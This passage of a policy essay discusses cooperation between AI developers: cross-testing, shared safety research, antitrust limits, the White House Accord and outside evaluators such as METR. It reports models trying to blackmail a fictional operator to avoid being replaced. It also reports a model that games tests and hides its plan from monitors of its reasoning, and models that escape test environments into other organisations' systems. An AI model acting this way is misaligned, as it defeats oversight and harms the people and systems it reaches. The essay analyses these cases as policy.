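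The record is consistent with the argument about secrecy but doesn't really test it, because accusations of copying, tighter controls and mutual suspicion have appeared together, and any of them could have caused the others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that secrecy about AI has not reached the level of the nuclear arms race, which leaves governments some openness to preserve.

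*Early timing* has the least support. In 2024, before any model had caused much alarm, the two sides met in Geneva and talked past each other. In May 2026, a month after Anthropic's warning about Mythos, they agreed to start again. They agreed on the incident channel two months after the attack on Hugging Face. Nuclear rivals also tended to cooperate after a scare. But two attempts at a dialogue are too few to separate the effect of alarm from the effects of a change of US president and both governments' wish for a trade deal.

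## Cooperation between developers today

Two competing developers have tested each other's models and published the results, a step the American and Chinese governments have not taken.

### Testing each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. They published separate reports in August, both titled *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025).

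| What the test measured | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to a developer's rules when a user pushes against them | OpenAI | The Claude models did well, slightly better than o3 in some tests |
| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Answering factual questions without looking anything up | OpenAI | The Claude models declined up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more mistakes |
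| Refusing to help simulated criminals and terrorists | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help than the Claude models or o3 |
| Telling users what they want to hear | Anthropic | Every model except o3 did this to a worrying degree at times |
| Blackmailing a fictional operator to stay in use | Anthropic | Models from both companies sometimes tried it |

Neither company's models did clearly better. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's reasoning models behaved as well as its own or better, though it had no commercial reason to say so. A rival's tests are also useful because the developer has not had a chance to tune its model to them.

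Each company tested models the other was already selling, through the public API, and neither shared model weights, training methods or anything unreleased. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, so by the time the findings appeared it was already replacing the models Anthropic had tested. Anthropic had meanwhile cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. It said access for safety testing could continue.

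OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a more formal arrangement in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the story, and 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of it, gives the terms. The contract would have been legally binding. Each company would have had access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

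According to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, the plan reached the contract stage but failed because of a "structural trap" that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. The terms suggest the trap may be that each company stood to learn fairly little, since outsiders already routinely test public models, while a binding contract would have exposed it to lawsuits and given its fiercest competitor a list of its product's faults. The companies would have learned much more from testing unreleased models, but neither was offering those. Either could also walk away without a penalty. This explanation is a guess, and an ordinary dispute between lawyers could also have ended the plan.

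The dislike between Anthropic and OpenAI has probably made cooperation harder. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without their rivalry.

### Sharing warnings and lessons

Most exchange between developers is less direct. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that let people get round a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to misuse or break into models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

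The forum's members have more incentive to report flaws than dangerous capabilities. If one company finds a trick that defeats its safeguards, the same trick probably works on its rivals' models, and the company loses little by warning them. Reporting a dangerous new capability, however, also reveals to competitors how far the company has got. Ding's confidential channel worked by excluding rivals, but the forum's members are rivals. They are likely to report flaws readily and capabilities late, if at all. Outsiders cannot check this, since the exchanges are private.

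Researchers from competing companies have also published together. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) has authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several independent institutes. It is about models that write out their reasoning before they answer. On hard problems these models need this text as a kind of working memory, so a person or a second AI system can read it and sometimes catch a plan to cheat or deceive.

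Korbak and colleagues warn that developers could easily lose this advantage. Long training that rewards only the final answer may push the reasoning away from readable language. Training the model to write reasoning that looks good may teach it to hide things, and new designs may do without written reasoning. The researchers ask developers to measure how well monitors can read each model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train the model and whether to deploy it.

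A joint paper suits this problem because each company has a reason to abandon readable reasoning. A design that reasons in an unreadable internal code might be faster or cheaper, and a company that refused to use it would lose business to one that did. The paper is not binding, but it makes clear what would be lost, and a company that gave up readable reasoning would at least know what its competitors' researchers thought of that.

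Researchers at OpenAI had already tested one of these warnings. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks. The model sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem, and it often wrote down its plan to cheat. When the researchers penalised it for reasoning that mentioned cheating, it eventually learned to cheat without writing down the plan, so anyone who read only its reasoning would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

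Rivals can use this finding by leaving something out of training, which could save them from a mistake that is hard to notice. It is about as safe to share as a training result can be, since unlike RLHF it does not make a product more useful. It also makes it easier to be cautious without slowing anyone down, which may be why a company was willing to publish it.

Companies have disclosed accidents too. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI reported similar cases. By September 2026, the three competitors therefore had public evidence that they all had trouble containing models during tests.

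### The call to pace the frontier

That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to pace frontier AI development so that safety research and public institutions could catch up with AI capabilities. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), his first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Amodei thought that government mediation would help, and that companies would need a narrow waiver from competition law to have some safety discussions.

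Two days later Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied that the company did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports both statements. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI also voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

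More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development. The letter asked for this research to come before any restraint. That is close to the argument for early joint study, since nobody can keep to an agreed pace without a way to measure it.

Critics warned that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in front. If everyone has to slow down, the leaders keep their rank and profits, and newcomers have less chance of overtaking them. A government rulebook can have the same effect if only large companies help write it. In August 2026 the White House had met the biggest developers and produced a voluntary framework for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy about it.

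An Anthropic employee answered the charge in a post preserved by the newsletter The Code, arguing that the company tries to make proposals that slow down frontier developers and help smaller competitors. California's SB 53, a transparency law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic has also urged the White House to adopt tests that are stricter for frontier models than for weaker ones.

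This is a fair answer to the worry about the cost of complying, but it creates a safety problem. If a limit holds back only the leaders, the companies behind them will catch up, and more developers will reach the limit together. In the race models, having more developers close together at the frontier is more dangerous once anyone breaks the agreement. A limit that froze everyone's position would avoid this, but it would also do what the critics fear.

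Anthropic published a set of measures for tracking the speed of AI development, Wheatley reported in September in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). By December, OpenAI and Anthropic were sharing data on how fast their models were improving. They still disagreed about how to measure that speed and when to slow down, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026).

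Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that disagreement about what speed is too fast matters more than disagreement about how fast companies are moving. Their groups cooperated well when they knew where the danger began and failed completely when they knew only a wide range in which it might begin. Two companies with perfect data on their own speed would still resemble the groups that failed if they could not say what speed was too fast.

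### What competition law allows

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business) in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. They want an injunction and triple damages.

Stan notes that the complaint contains no leaked emails and does not allege that the safety fears are fake. It treats Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance, and cites Amodei's mention of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. A lawyer who reads the complaint will probably advise the next chief executive to say less, which is a problem for anyone who wants rivals to discuss restraint openly.

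The plaintiffs still have to show an agreement. Several executives who publicly favour the same idea have not necessarily made one, and each company might slow down for its own reasons. But if a court did find an agreement, good intentions might not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

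American antitrust law treats joint research much more leniently than other agreements between competitors. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against its harm to competition, and companies that notify the government of a venture face ordinary rather than triple damages. The law therefore makes it fairly easy for developers to study a danger together but risky for them to agree to slow down because of what they find, and the argument for joint research depends on their being able to do both.

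Courts have a reason to be wary even of joint safety work. In 1969 the US justice department sued the main American car makers over a joint programme on pollution controls that dated from the 1950s. It alleged that they had used the programme to avoid competing over the controls and to delay fitting them. The companies settled the case. A joint safety programme can slow safety work at every company involved, and the public cannot easily distinguish this from honest cooperation.

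Companies can reduce the legal risk by publishing methods and letting others decide whether to use them, or by asking the justice department in advance whether it would object to a plan, although its approval would not stop private plaintiffs such as these four from suing. Only Congress could give them reliable protection. A legal limit on every developer's pace would solve more of the problem than a waiver, because no developer would have to trust a rival's promise.

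### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

- controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including measures to stop it from hacking other systems;
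- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The agreement contains only a short provision for shared work, under which the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. In Bucknall and colleagues' terms, these are protocols. Sharing them reveals few secrets but also teaches rivals little that is new. Mascellino's account mentions no duty to exchange test results or to tell the other signatories about a dangerous finding.

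Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. Its signatories do not agree on what it achieved. Amodei stressed that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as companies accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it something "the whole industry could come to" (The Hitavada, 2026, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*). The need for terms the whole industry could accept may explain why the accord does not mention speed, the subject on which the companies were most divided.

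Gan argues that the accord will therefore not slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much as before from going faster. His model gives an idea of how much that omission could matter. If the audits persuaded every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the risk of catastrophe in his scenario would fall from 75% to 54%. A common rule on the share of computing power used for capability research would lengthen the dangerous period from 18 months to 69 and cut the risk to 4%. These figures rest on an assumed scenario, but the gap between the two policies is so large that it would probably remain under quite different assumptions about the starting risk.

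The model also shows why a company might call for a slowdown without slowing down itself. If only one laboratory adopts the careful pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost.

### Unreleased models and outside evaluators

None of these arrangements gives a rival access to the most important models. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that OpenAI and Anthropic face pressure from employees who reportedly fear that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. The column adds that safety is becoming harder for China's AI industry to ignore.

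Keeping such a model inside the company prevents the public from misusing it. But the company can still use it to build its next model, and a rival that sees only released products will misjudge how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain.

Giving outside evaluators access to developers' internal information is the most promising answer so far. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, closely examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's published account.

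An evaluator can examine a company's unreleased model, internal research plans and failed tests, then tell the public how dangerous the situation seems without revealing how to train the model. Rivals learn the conclusion and know that someone who owns no shares in the company has checked it. An evaluator who works inside two companies can also judge both by the same standard, which would give rivals something like a shared picture of the danger even if they never exchanged files.

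METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early test of this. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that important evidence was missing, and it listed what it could and could not discuss. Readers could therefore see that they had to take a lot on trust.

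The evaluators also found a difference between the public and private versions of an Anthropic report that the public would not otherwise have known about. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Nobody had lied, but a rival deciding how hard to race would draw different conclusions from "less than two" and "about two".

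That correction may also have sped up the race. Even when a report's methods are redacted, competitors can still learn from it that a rival has doubled its speed. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human help.) Ding found the same problem with public warnings. Evaluators could reduce it by reporting some results only to governments, or by reporting on several companies at once so that none stands out.

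Evaluators also depend on the companies' permission, and companies can withdraw it. A bank, by contrast, cannot turn away government examiners.

### Whether sharing has slowed anyone

The best measurement of any company's pace comes from METR's assessment, which shows a worrying acceleration at Anthropic. Capabilities there were advancing at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary. AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) noted the contrast with what Anthropic had been asking of the industry.

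Anthropic is therefore warning about a race while taking part in it. The warnings may still be sincere, because a company that feared a race could join it if it expected its rivals to continue, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But outsiders and rivals cannot tell such a company from one that uses safety talk to win customers, and Anthropic's planned sale of shares makes it harder still. Basu, citing Reuters, says the prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

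No company has publicly attributed a delayed release or a slower training run to a rival's findings or to joint research. The Information reports that OpenAI is rethinking some of its safety strategies, but in response to fears among its employees and others. Sharing research seems to have influenced other decisions, such as what companies test for, which flaws they fix and how they treat a model's written reasoning. Those changes may well have made some models safer, but they did not require any company to fall behind its competitors.

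This is only modest evidence against the argument. The companies have shared little about their strongest models, most of the sharing is less than two years old, and they might have raced even harder without it. A company could also have held back a model because of a rival's finding without disclosing it. Still, the companies with the most contact, the most shared evidence and leaders who publicly favour a slower pace have been speeding up. Anyone who expects shared research to produce restraint without a binding rule has to explain why it has not begun to do so among these companies.

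Faster progress in capabilities also makes restraint harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, with *α* − *β* at 0.10 and *g* at 0.5, doubling the top speed of capabilities while safety progress stays the same would raise the hazard needed to sustain pacing from 5% a year to 15%. To bring it back to 5%, safety research would have to speed up at least threefold, or governments would have to change what the companies gain by going first.

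The signatories of the accord and the members of the Frontier Model Forum are also all American. Chinese developers can read the published papers but do not take part in the private exchanges. Therefore, even if the American companies agreed to slow down, each could still say that someone else was not slowing down.
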